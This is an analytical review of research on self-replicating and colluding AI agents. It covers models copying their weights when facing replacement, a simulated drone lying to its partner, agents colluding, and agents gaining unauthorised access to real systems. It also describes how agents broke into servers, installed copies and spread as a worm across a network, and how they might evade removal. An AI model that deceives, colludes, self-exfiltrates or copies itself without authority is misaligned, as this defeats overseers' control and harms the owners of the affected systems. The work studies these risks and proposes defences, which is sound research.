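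In one experiment, two simulated drones explored a map. The first drone knew what each square was worth and had to tell the second, which couldn't see the map. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. Over eight runs, 72 of the first drone's 128 reports were false, and every run included false reports. In one round, the first drone reported a square worth 2 as worth 0, and a square worth 1 as worth 2. The second drone chose the square worth 1, and the first took the square worth 2. The lie left the team's score unchanged but moved a point from the second drone to the first.

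Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards for individual agents can't prevent such failures alone, and found that warnings against collusion or unfairness were often not enough when agents still benefited from bad behaviour. But these experiments don't show that well-aligned agents start to misbehave in groups. The drones' instructions gave the first drone a reason to lie, and a careful test of that drone alone, with a simulated partner, might have revealed the lie. The pricing and queueing experiments are better evidence of a group problem, because the harm depended on what several agents did.

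Agents can also learn bad behaviour from one another. Han and colleagues had eight copies of a model play a three-round game. Each agent chose whether to join a collusive plan, which paid off only if enough agents joined. When the plan needed four agents, 77% colluded without training against collusion. That training reduced the rate to 57% with DPO and 36% with GRPO, but the rates rose again as agents saw collusion succeed. In one GRPO-trained group, five of the eight agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

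If the plan needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed, and collusion often fell almost to zero. The same training could therefore work or fail depending on how many agents had to misbehave before they benefited. In one version of the game, however, "collusion" meant investing in a shared pool that made everyone richer if enough agents took part, so the word makes the result sound worse than it is. The experiment shows that a group's experience can overcome a trained preference, good or bad.

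### How well the experiments support the argument

No experiment described here showed an aligned language model's descendants becoming dangerous over many generations of reproduction. Han and colleagues and Huang and colleagues studied real models that did not reproduce, while Eicher studied reproduction without using real models. In every case, researchers decided what to reward. Cadotte accepts that today's AI systems generally have only some of the features the argument requires.

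No one has shown that unsafe variants of an AI agent tend to leave more successors, although the worked example depends on this. In a breeder scenario, they could plausibly leave fewer, because a company that caught an agent making unauthorised copies would probably delete it. If high-risk agents left 0.9 successors each instead of 1.1, selection would reduce their share from 1% to less than 0.01% in 48 generations.

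Retraining can also counteract selection. Suppose developers test every successor and retrain any that makes an unauthorised copy, so that it behaves like the low-risk variant. If high-risk agents leave 10% more successors, their share still falls as long as retraining corrects more than about 9% of those successors. Watching each successor make ten copies in a test would catch about 18% of the high-risk ones. That is enough if developers repeat the test in every generation and agents behave the same way in it as they do elsewhere. Ofria's programs were tested in every generation, but they behaved differently in the test.

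Training also held up well in one of Han and colleagues' experiments. Eight agents bargained for six rounds over a number, such as a limit on night-time noise. Some were told to push it up and others to push it down. Untrained agents increasingly moved in the wrong direction as the rounds went on, but DPO-trained agents rarely did so in any round.

Differences in the training examples may explain why DPO worked here but not in the mathematics experiment. Han and colleagues took the bargaining examples from complete games, so the model had practised resisting pressure in later rounds, whereas the mathematics examples were single answers with no history of rewards. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it suggests that alignment lasts longer if training includes the kinds of experience that agents will later accumulate.

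The argument is therefore strongest as a warning that a safety test of the founder doesn't establish that its descendants are safe. They may still be safe, but how much the founder's alignment helps keep them so depends on what they inherit, which of them spread, and whether anyone keeps checking them.

### Alignment methods that might transfer

The simplest way to preserve alignment is to reset agents regularly to a tested version, as Shulman's copy groups would. In the mathematics experiment, the drift came entirely from the record of past rewards, so deleting the record would return the model to its earlier behaviour. To avoid losing useful knowledge too, developers could let agents keep facts about their work but not records of which shortcuts were rewarded, although the two might be hard to separate.

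A limit on every variant also holds up better under selection than a limit on the population average. If no agent has more than a 0.5% chance of making an unauthorised copy, the average can't exceed 0.5%, whichever variants become common. In the worked example, a 1% limit on each variant would have excluded the high-risk agents from the beginning. But auditors first have to find them, and a random sample of 50 agents has about a 60% chance of missing a variant that makes up 1% of the population. Auditors also have to check any modification that could create a new variant. Cadotte adds that a modification can leave the chance of an unauthorised copy unchanged but increase the number of copying attempts or the harm from each escape.

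Rules imposed on agents from outside don't depend on what the agents inherit. The $80 fee in the queueing experiment changed the agents' incentives, which a warning would not have done. Cadotte describes a framework by Zhu and Wang (2026) in which an agent that splits into several branches must divide its authority among them. An agent allowed to spend £1,000 could then have ten successors, but they could spend only £1,000 between them. The limit would work equally well for honest and dishonest successors, provided none of them could alter the accounts or get money elsewhere.

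Tests can transfer too, if developers repeat and revise them. Developers need to sample the agents currently running and give extra weight to lineages that are spreading quickly. They also need evidence from ordinary use, since any fixed test favours variants that behave differently during the test. Ofria's last method worked because it measured the trait he cared about in the environment where it mattered. AI developers could do the same for unauthorised copying if hosts reported every new instance. It would be much harder for a trait such as honesty, because nobody can count it.

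## Whether a population can grow when each agent is contained

Copies are easier to count than honesty, so people could try to contain a population by counting how many successors each agent leaves. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of successors per agent per generation, after losses. If R is 0.5, a lineage of 100 agents falls to about 50 in the next generation and 25 in the one after that. A single agent and all its descendants then number, on average,

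1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

which is 2 agents if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. An isolated lineage with R below one always dies out eventually. Cadotte notes that Anthropic aims to keep R below one for unauthorised copies.

A population is much more likely to grow large once R passes one. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) reports a simulation in which each agent asks to start eight copies and a service approves some of the requests. When R was 0.9, no population reached 100,000 agents. When R was 1.1, 21% did, even though the service refused about 86% of requests. With eight requests per agent, any approval rate above 12.5% puts R above one, so a high refusal rate is reassuring only if agents make few requests.

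People usually measure R for one lineage under one set of conditions. Even if every measurement is below one, the whole population can grow if new lineages keep arriving, conditions change, or agents help one another.

### A continuing supply of escapes

Staff who are good at removing escaped agents may still not prevent new escapes. In a made-up example, a company runs 1,000 authorised agents, and their number grows by 10% per generation. Each generation also produces unauthorised copies equal to 1% of its size, so the first 1,000 agents produce 10. Staff remove unauthorised agents fast enough that each leaves 0.5 successors on average.

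After one generation there are 10 unauthorised agents. After two there are 16, because the first 10 have left about 5 successors and 11 new copies have escaped. If Hₜ is the number of authorised agents after t generations and Uₜ the number of unauthorised ones, then

Hₜ = H₀aᵗ

Uₜ₊₁ = bUₜ + cHₜ

where H₀ is 1,000, a is 1.1, b is 0.5 and c is 0.01. The escapes of each generation shrink by half in every later one. Adding up what remains of all of them gives a geometric series, whose sum is

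Uₜ = cH₀ (aᵗ − bᵗ) / (a − b)

After 50 generations there are 10 × 117.4 / 0.6, or about 1,960, unauthorised agents. From then on their number grows by 10% per generation, the same rate as the authorised population, although every unauthorised lineage eventually dies out.

Even if staff stopped every unauthorised agent before it reproduced, there would still be about 1,070 in generation 50, all of them new arrivals. Halving the supply instead, from 1% to 0.5%, would reduce the number slightly more, to about 980.

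If the authorised population stayed at 1,000, the unauthorised one would level off at 20. But harm may depend on the total over time, which counts each unauthorised agent again in every generation it survives. Each escape adds 2 to this total when R is 0.5, so ten escapes per generation add 20 per generation for as long as the company operates. Cadotte shows that the total stays finite only if the number of escapes does. If escapes start at 10 and fall by 10% per generation, there will be 100 escapes and the total will be 200. If the number of escapes is instead 10 divided by the generation number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), their sum has no limit, even though the number per generation approaches zero. It would take about 12,000 generations to reach 100 escapes this way, so this case is mainly of mathematical interest.

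Each escape is also another chance for a mutation that lets the agents spread. Cadotte cites a 2003 model by Antia and colleagues of diseases that keep spilling over from animals to people. Each outbreak fades at first, but one of them may produce a mutant with R above one. The growing company in the example would have about 11,600 escapes in 50 generations. If one escape in 10,000 led to a self-sustaining lineage, the chance of at least one would be about 69%. Pushing R further below one still helps because shorter outbreaks contain fewer agents that could mutate.

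### Rules that contain a population only when they stay the same

Companies patch their defences and move work between computers, which changes the rules under which agents reproduce. Cadotte gives an example with two types of agent and two rules. Under rule A, only type 2 agents reproduce, and each is replaced by two of type 1. Under rule B, only type 1 agents reproduce, and each is replaced by two of type 2.

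| Generation | Rule A every time | Rules A and B in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 of type 2 | 100 of type 2 |
| 1 | 200 of type 1 | 200 of type 1 |
| 2 | None | 400 of type 2 |
| 3 | None | 800 of type 1 |
| 4 | None | 1,600 of type 2 |

Either rule alone ends the population within two generations, but alternating them doubles it every generation. After 40 generations, a single type 2 agent would have about 1.1 trillion descendants. If rule B came first, however, the 100 type 2 agents would leave no successors.

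Something like this could happen if staff cleared two data centres in turn. Suppose they wipe the first centre, and the agents in the second then all move onto the empty machines, doubling in number. Staff next wipe the second centre, which is now empty, and the agents move back, doubling again. If staff had wiped the first centre again instead, they would have caught every agent.

The effect doesn't depend on one type being completely unable to reproduce. In a milder version, every agent leaves at least 0.1 successors of each type under both rules. The population eventually shrinks by about 45% per generation if either rule stays in force, but it still doubles if the rules alternate. Cadotte checked all 256 possible eight-generation schedules and found that 58 would make the population grow if repeated.

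A stricter defence can therefore turn a shrinking population into a growing one. Suppose each agent leaves 0.9 successors of its own type whatever the rule, so the population shrinks by 10% per generation. A company then adopts the two rules from the milder version. Each rule looks like a clear improvement when tested separately, but the population doubles when the company alternates them.

The order of random events can matter in the same way. In another of Cadotte's models, good and bad generations are equally common, and a good one roughly doubles the population while a bad one roughly halves it. The population has a 50% chance of more than tripling within two generations if every generation is like the first, but no chance if good and bad generations alternate.

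### Lineages that help one another

Two lineages that would each die out alone may survive together. One might supply passwords that the other needs, while the other supplies storage. Cadotte simulated two lineages of 256 agents. Each agent had a 75% chance of leaving one successor, and an agent that met a partner from the other lineage had a 75% chance of leaving one more. Meetings were more likely when partners were more common.

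After 12 generations, a lineage on its own had shrunk to about 8 agents on average. Two lineages that shared the environment but got no benefit from meeting did no better. When meetings helped, both lineages grew to about 5,000 agents on average, and both grew in all 32 runs. Testing each lineage separately would have shown it declining every time.

Whether two partner lineages grow depends on the size of each, not just their combined size. Suppose a lineage gets half the maximum benefit when it has 1,000 partners in the other lineage. In a version of the model without randomness, 1,000 agents of one lineage and 250 of the other decline at first but then grow without limit. A larger population, with 2,000 of one and 100 of the other, dies out because the bigger lineage has too few partners.

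### The critical population size

Agents of the same kind can also help one another. Some animals do better in larger groups. In 1932, Allee and Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. If members of a species depend on one another strongly enough, a small population dies out while a larger one grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect.

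In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) apply this idea to agents that try to obtain computers and start more agents without permission. They count an agent as a member of the population only if it is running and can help add others, so a copied file alone doesn't count. New members needn't be copies, because agents can also recruit systems that are already running, as happened in the Hugging Face incident.

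The model works in rounds. In each round, the N members make one joint attempt to expand, which succeeds with probability p(N). A success adds g new agents per member, and the population loses a fraction μ of its members whether or not the attempt succeeds. The expected change in each round is

N × [g × p(N) − μ]

so the population grows, on average, when p(N) is greater than μ/g. In an illustrative case, μ is 0.1 and g is 0.5, so the success rate must exceed 20%.

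If agents work separately and each succeeds 5% of the time, they add 2.5% to their number in each round and lose 10%. A thousand such agents decline at the same rate as ten. Cooperation changes this because p(N) rises with N. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through many possible sequences of steps. Searching one step deeper eliminates a constant fraction of the remaining failures, but multiplies the work by a constant factor. The failure rate therefore falls as a power of the work done. If N agents share the work without duplicating it, they do N times as much as one, and

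1 − p(N) = (1 − p₁) × N⁻ᵝ

where p₁ is the success rate of one agent and β (beta) measures how much they gain from working together. If β is 0.1, each doubling of the population cuts the failure rate by about 7%.

At the critical size, the success rate is exactly μ/g. With a 5% success rate for one agent, this gives

0.95 × N⁻⁰·¹ = 0.8

N = (0.95 / 0.8)¹⁰ ≈ 5.6

so the threshold is about six agents. Five agents slowly decline, while 100 of the same agents succeed in about 40% of their attempts and grow by about 10% per round.

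The threshold is very sensitive to the numbers. If the loss rate were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the threshold would be about 99 agents, and at 0.3 it would be about 5,700. At 0.5 or above, no population could grow, even if every attempt succeeded. A moderate improvement in finding and stopping agents can therefore raise the threshold greatly, which is encouraging for defenders, but small improvements in the agents can lower it just as much.

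The formula also describes averages. With one shared attempt per round, the population grows by 40% after a success and shrinks by 10% after a failure. Because these changes compound, a typical population grows only if the success rate is above about 24%, which requires about nine agents. Populations of six to eight agents would usually shrink, although a few would by chance grow enough to raise the average.

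### What happens when the assumptions fail

Crawley and Tanaka assume that computers never run short, that the loss rate is the same at every population size, and that the mix of agents stays fixed. They acknowledge that none of these has to be true.

Scarcity limits how large a population can become but may not prevent its initial growth. Suppose g falls steadily from 0.5 to zero as the agents fill 10,000 places. The threshold stays at about six, but growth stops at about 6,700 agents.

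The loss rate could rise with population size because large groups are easier to notice. If each doubling of the population raised the loss rate by 15%, starting from 10% for a single agent, no population in the example would grow. The loss rate could also fall with population size, because a security team that can handle a limited number of agents a day would catch a smaller share of a larger population. This would lower the threshold.

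The threshold changes when the mix of agents changes. For example, selection might make better collaborators more common, so a population that started below the threshold could end up above it without growing.

Teamwork may also be less efficient than the basic model assumes. Crawley and Tanaka tried several possibilities for a population in which 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035.

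| How useful joint work changes with population size | Populations that grow |
|---|---|
| It rises in proportion to the number of agents | Above about 463 |
| It rises more slowly, as the number to the power 0.72 | Above about 1,714 |
| It levels off as numbers pass roughly 1,500 | Above about 550 |
| It peaks at 1,500 agents and then falls | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

When joint work levels off, a threshold exists only if β is above about 0.026. If β is lower, every population declines, because extra agents stop being useful before the success rate reaches 20%.

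Neither Cadotte nor Crawley and Tanaka measured a real population of self-copying agents. The nearest evidence in *Ecology of AI Agents* comes from tests in which OpenAI ran 1, 4 and 16 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol together. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to the results and found that β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069 on a software security test, depending on how much reasoning the model did, and from 0.113 to 0.328 on a test of difficult web searches. Each value rests on only three group sizes, and neither test involved adding agents to a population. The range from the security test alone would move the threshold in the illustrative case from six agents to anywhere between about 12 and about 970. The model is a good reason to look for a threshold, but nobody can yet use it to locate one.

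### Limiting total escapes

Cadotte proposes guarantees that cover the whole supply of unauthorised agents. One of them limits the expected number of escapes over all time. Suppose the authorised population starts at W agents and shrinks, on average, to at most a fraction q of its size in each generation, apart from S agents that people add from outside over the whole period. If each authorised agent produces at most ℓ escapes per generation on average, the expected total is at most

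ℓ × (W + S) / (1 − q)

For example, a population of 1,000 agents that shrinks by 10% per generation, with no additions, produces 1,000 + 900 + 810 + … = 10,000 chances of escape. If each chance has a 1% probability of leading to an escape, the expected number of escapes is at most 100. To keep the probability of any escape below 1% by this calculation, the company would need an escape rate of one in a million.

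The guarantee applies only to authorised populations that are dying out, which few companies would want. A company with a growing population can still limit the expected number of escapes over a fixed period. Over 50 generations, the agents of the company whose population grows by 10% per generation have about 1.16 million chances to escape. To expect no more than 100 escapes, the company needs an escape rate below about 1 in 11,600, instead of 1 in 100. It would have to keep improving its controls as the population grew to prevent the number of escapes from growing too.

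A simpler method is to limit the total number of launches. *Reachability, Not Observation* shows that a finite launch budget contains a population even when the reproduction number, R, is above one. For example, a launch service that stops after starting 5,000 agents limits the population whatever the value of R. The whole lineage has to share one budget, because if each agent got its own, the total would grow with the population. The budget can't restrain agents that have found another way to start copies.

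### Certifying combinations of rules

To deal with changing rules, Cadotte gives each type of agent a weight and adds up the weights of the whole population. If every rule reduces this total by at least some fixed percentage, the population will shrink whatever order people apply the rules in, even if they choose each rule after seeing how the population has responded.

Suppose that under one rule each type 2 agent leaves two type 1 successors, while under the other each type 1 agent leaves 0.3 type 2 successors. Give type 1 a weight of 1 and type 2 a weight of 2.5. The first rule replaces a weight of 2.5 with 2, a fall of 20%. The second replaces 1 with 0.75, a fall of 25%. The combination is therefore safe, even though type 2 agents leave two successors under the first rule.

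The rules in the table of alternating generations fail the test because no weights work for both. Rule A would require two type 1 agents to weigh less than one type 2 agent, while rule B would require two type 2 agents to weigh less than one type 1 agent. The test is right to reject these rules, since alternating them makes the population grow.

The method also gives more realistic estimates. In Cadotte's service with 100 agents in two pools, testing each rule separately would predict at most 175 attempts to create a successor. But if the service alternates between the two rules, the expected number can reach 400, which is the limit the weighted total gives from the start.

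If a combination fails, limiting how often the rules change may be enough. In the milder version of the alternating rules, Cadotte proves that the population eventually declines if each rule stays in force for at least two generations. The population can still grow briefly after a switch, so this would be a poor safeguard if even a short surge could do serious harm.

Limiting the average population doesn't prevent surges either. In another model, scaled here to start with 1,000 agents, 20 agents arrive per generation and one of two rules applies at random. The expected population settles at about 210. But if the process continues forever, the two rules will eventually happen to alternate strictly for long runs, and the population will at some point exceed any given limit.

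These guarantees hold only if people know all the rules. Agents that can modify themselves may create new rules, and checking only one modification ahead can miss the danger. In one of Cadotte's examples, neither the original agent nor its only possible immediate variant can produce an unauthorised successor, but a variant of that variant can. Cadotte therefore asks developers to prove that every change an agent could inherit leaves it within the approved set of rules. He accepts that nobody yet knows how to check this for large numbers of real agents.

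### Testing larger populations gradually

Crawley and Tanaka recommend that AI companies study whole populations of agents under controlled conditions, a practice they call ecological red teaming. Researchers would estimate the critical size by measuring how the success rate rises with the number of agents, how many new agents each success could support, and how quickly defenders would shut agents down. Companies would then increase their deployments in steps and stay below the estimate, which Crawley and Tanaka call population pacing. Each generation of models would need a new estimate, because the critical size is smaller for more capable agents.

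OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups working on security-related tasks cover at most 16 agents. In the example with a threshold of 463, a population of 16 would decline during a test, and OpenAI might wrongly conclude that a population of 10,000 would decline too.

Small steps could also require many attempts. In that example, doubling the group from 16 to 32 raises its success rate from 10% to about 12%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need roughly 3,300 attempts with each group size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Larger steps would make the difference easier to detect, but would also increase the risk of passing the threshold by accident. Researchers could reduce that risk by letting agents gain only simulated computers, provided the agents behaved as they would with real ones.

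Companies could also keep agents from cooperating. In the case with a six-agent threshold, 1,000 agents that worked together would grow, but 250 isolated groups of four would each decline. Isolating agents might be easier than finding the exact threshold. But it would give up much of what makes large groups useful, and it would fail if the groups found a way to communicate.

The threshold also does not depend on who owns the agents. If two companies each ran 300 agents and the critical size was 463, both would be below it. If their agents began to work together, the combined population of 600 would be above it, and neither company would have detected the danger in its own tests.

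## Whether AI systems can already reproduce on their own

Growth thresholds matter in practice only if agents can add working copies of themselves without people's help. To do that, an agent has to get through four stages:

1. It obtains resources, by renting a computer or breaking into one that has enough memory and processing power.
2. It installs a working copy there, which means transferring or downloading the weights, code and instructions and getting the model to answer requests.
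3. It persists, so that the copy keeps running after a restart, an unpaid bill or an attempt to remove it.
4. The copy repeats the process on another computer.

Tests of individual stages can make agents look more capable than they are. An agent with an independent 80% chance of passing each of four stages completes the whole cycle only 41% of the time, and two cycles in a row about 17% of the time.

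### Early tests of separate stages

Pan and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested had copied themselves. Air, Volkov and colleagues note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B succeeded 70% of the time. But the model started with direct access to the computer that would hold the copy, so the result is evidence that it could install a copy, not that it could obtain the resources to do so.

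AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, covered more of the process in 2025 with RepliBench, a set of tests that scores each skill separately. The seven leading models it tested were good at obtaining computing power, for example at finding their way around a cloud provider's website, but they struggled to install copies of themselves and to keep their access.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. If the tries are independent, a model can reach 50% with only about a 7% chance of success on each try. AISI warned that a model could pass every task and still fail to combine them. The models tested are now old, so RepliBench's results are most useful as a baseline.

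### From 6% to 81% in nine months

Air and colleagues, at the nonprofit Palisade Research, tested several stages of self-replication in a single run. They told an agent to break into a server and install a complete, working copy of an AI system there. The server was undefended and had one deliberately planted weakness, of a common kind that is easy to exploit. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

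| Model doing the copying | Whose weights it copied | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
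| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |

The rise from 6% to 81% is too large to be due to chance, and the two Claude models were released only nine months apart. But the Claude agents installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own servers. A lineage that began this way would start with a highly capable model, but all later generations would have Qwen's lower success rate.

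The table also leaves out runs where the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs. Counting refusals as failures would lower its success rate from 33% to 15%, and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19% to 7%. Refusals are an obstacle to copying, but someone who wanted to release an agent could try different wording or a different model.

Qwen3.5-122B's main difficulty came after it broke into the server. It gained full control of the server in 64% of the runs it didn't refuse, but the helper agent it started then found the model's files in only 26%. This agrees with AISI's finding that installation was a weak point.

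To test whether a copy could replicate again, Air and colleagues saved a successful copy, restarted it and gave it a new server with a different weakness. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first server, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, a chain of copies with one try at each server would get through all three about once in 1,000 attempts. The copies had the same weights as their parents, so the rates may have fallen because the servers were different.

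In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave a single instruction to a Qwen3.6-27B agent on a machine in Canada. The agent copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. This happened within 2 hours and 41 minutes without further help, and Air and colleagues then stopped the experiment. They had prepared the three target machines and made sure that each agent could find the next one. Each agent also left only one successor, so this was a chain and not yet a growing population.

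Anthropic gave autonomous replication less weight in its safety policy while models were getting better at it. As Air and colleagues recount, this ability originally triggered stronger safeguards under the policy. Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026.

### A worm on a simulated company network

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the weaknesses those attacks exploit. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that used a language model to plan its attack on each machine it reached (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026).

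They released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with planted weaknesses. On average, it gained a high level of access to 23.1 machines and installed copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest line of descent in a run was 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. At a constant growth rate, each generation would have been about 1.5 times as large as the last. Growth would be slower on a network where fewer machines had a usable weakness or where staff removed copies as they appeared.

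The worm's model was small enough to run on one graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most language models. Copies of the worm on weaker machines, including smart devices, could not run the model themselves, so they sent their questions to machines with such a chip. Like the agents that consist of a few text files, these copies relied on a model running elsewhere.

Guan and colleagues also gave the model a lot of help through software that divided the work into phases, kept track of discoveries and supplied technical knowledge that a small model lacks. They argue that earlier tests underestimated small models by leaving out this kind of support. This is plausible, and it means that a lineage could become better at reproducing if somebody improved its software, even if its weights stayed the same. The success rate therefore reflects both the model and the researchers' engineering.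 But Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide, so it was less capable than they could have made it.

### Anthropic's tests on household devices

The tests by Palisade and by Guan and colleagues needed powerful chips. Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether cheap household devices would be enough. Their study for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, was published on 12 October and contains several tests that are easy to confuse.

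In one test, researchers bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each and ran Google's Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), across them. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take more than 21 minutes. *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that the researchers themselves divided the model among the boxes. The test therefore shows that such hardware can run a fairly large model, but not that the model can install itself there.

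In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a language model working on nine types of unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight. The task covers much of the second stage, and ordinary malware can't do it unless a programmer has prepared for each type of device.

The third test covered the whole cycle in simplified form. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to spread through eight virtual Android devices on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The devices had a debugging port that didn't require a password, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on what would happen in the real world.

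GLM-5.2 is also far too big for a television box. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) says that it ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device. Freedom Bunker is not a strong source, but 华尔街见闻 also reports that the installed model was small, with 8 billion parameters. As with Claude and Qwen, the model that did the work installed a different model. If the small model can't do what GLM-5.2 did, switching off GLM-5.2's server would stop the spread.

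Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at their past rate, they will match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026. A replicator that carried its own weights might follow soon after.

### Notes passed between instances

Anthropic tested the use of notes left by earlier instances in setting up devices. The 84% success rate that Digital Trends reported was the best result. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%.

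To show that selection also acted on these inherited notes, Zhou and Freeman would have needed instances with different notes to leave different numbers of successors. If each instance passes its notes to exactly one successor, every instance has the same fitness, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero. The whole rise of up to 39 percentage points would then come from the transmission term, which measures change between each instance and its successor.

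The same notes could easily matter for selection in a population that was actually reproducing. In a made-up example, every agent tries to copy itself onto each of two devices. Agents with poor notes succeed 45% of the time and leave 0.9 successors each on average, so their lineage shrinks. Agents with good notes succeed 84% of the time and leave 1.68. If the two lineages start at the same size, the one with good notes is about 23 times as large after five generations.

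### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents worked together when they broke into Hugging Face in July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

This is strong evidence that agents can coordinate without permission, but not that they can reproduce. OpenAI had started the agents for its evaluation, and the attack grew because existing agents joined it. Such recruitment can be fast, and Crawley and Tanaka count it as growth in their model. But unless a group can also make copies, it can't become larger than the number of agents that people have already started.

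Coordination could make reproduction easier. An agent that can't install a copy of itself might get help from one that can, and agents with no common ancestor can send each other useful notes. Companies that test only whether a single agent can copy itself could miss both possibilities.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own security test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's most powerful models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

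### How serious the practical barriers are

The most common criticism of the replication tests is that the researchers made the targets easy to break into. Michael Bailey, a computer security professor at Georgia Tech who has studied worms since the early 2000s, makes this point about Anthropic's study in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* The study's network was virtual, and breaking in was trivial. Bailey is right that success rates against such targets are weak evidence of success rates elsewhere. But the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that real systems don't always keep agents out. Many cheap devices also have poor security, and according to Centrum.cz, some television boxes ship with the same kind of debugging port open.

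Bailey also calls "self-replicating" something of a misnomer, partly because the researchers' model, unlike a worm or virus, was split across many devices. A model split this way could still reproduce by setting up a second group of devices, but it would be fragile. If each of 15 devices had a 2% chance of going offline on a given day, the group would lose at least one on about 26% of days. To keep working, the model would need spare copies of its parts on other devices.

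A model's size also makes it harder to copy. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and transferring it at 100 megabits a second takes 72 minutes. A company that monitors its network should notice this, which supports Hintze's argument that a large model could hardly spread in secret. But a household with a television box probably doesn't monitor its network. In a few of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. The download was just as large, and it depended on a company that could restrict it.

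A lineage could use smaller models, but they are much less capable. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters (a 768-megabyte file) on the cheap computer that controls some devices in his house, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This was one person's informal test of a very small model, but an agent that makes such mistakes would have trouble with a task as long as copying itself.

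Hardware may be the hardest barrier to overcome. Zhou and Freeman used Kimwolf, a network of about two million hijacked devices, to estimate how much computing power household devices could provide. A network that size could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, but it would have at most the computing power of about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Anyone who only wanted computing power would do far better to break into a single data centre.

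Slow copying gives defenders time to respond only if they notice it, because even a slow lineage can grow large. Zhou and Freeman expect replicators on such devices to take days to double in number. Centrum.cz reports that preparing a device to run a model took 28 to 51 hours with a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours with a larger one. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one copy could become about 131,000 in 51 days, provided the copies kept finding suitable devices and nobody removed any.

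### Whether an agent needs to be told to copy itself

Air and colleagues instructed their agents to replicate, so they measured whether agents could do it, not whether they would choose to. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested tried to copy themselves when under pressure at work and given access to a group of computers. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Both experiments put models in situations where copying was a natural thing to try, so they don't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

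Whether AI systems can already reproduce on their own hardly matters if someone releases an agent on purpose. The experts who commented on Palisade's results in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals automating familiar attacks than about AI acting on its own.

The instruction to copy can also be inherited. In the chain from Canada to India, each agent passed the original instruction to its successor along with the weights, so a person had to give it only once. In a larger population, lineages that lost the instruction would leave fewer descendants than lineages that kept it. The need for an explicit instruction is a good reason to doubt that today's agents will start copying themselves spontaneously, but it is no reason to expect a lineage to stop once somebody has started it.

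### What nobody has demonstrated

The tests used different shortcuts, so their successes can't simply be added together.

| Test | How the agent got a computer | What it installed | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Researchers gave it access | Its own system | No copy went on to break into a new target |
| Air and colleagues, with Qwen | One planted weakness | Its own weights and software | Copies made further copies, three steps in all |
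| Air and colleagues, with Claude and GPT | One planted weakness | Qwen's weights and software | One step only |
| Guan and colleagues | Planted weaknesses across a network | Its own software, and the model where a machine could run it | Up to seven generations |
| Zhou and Freeman | An open port on every virtual device | A smaller model | GLM-5.2 spread the smaller model from a separate server |

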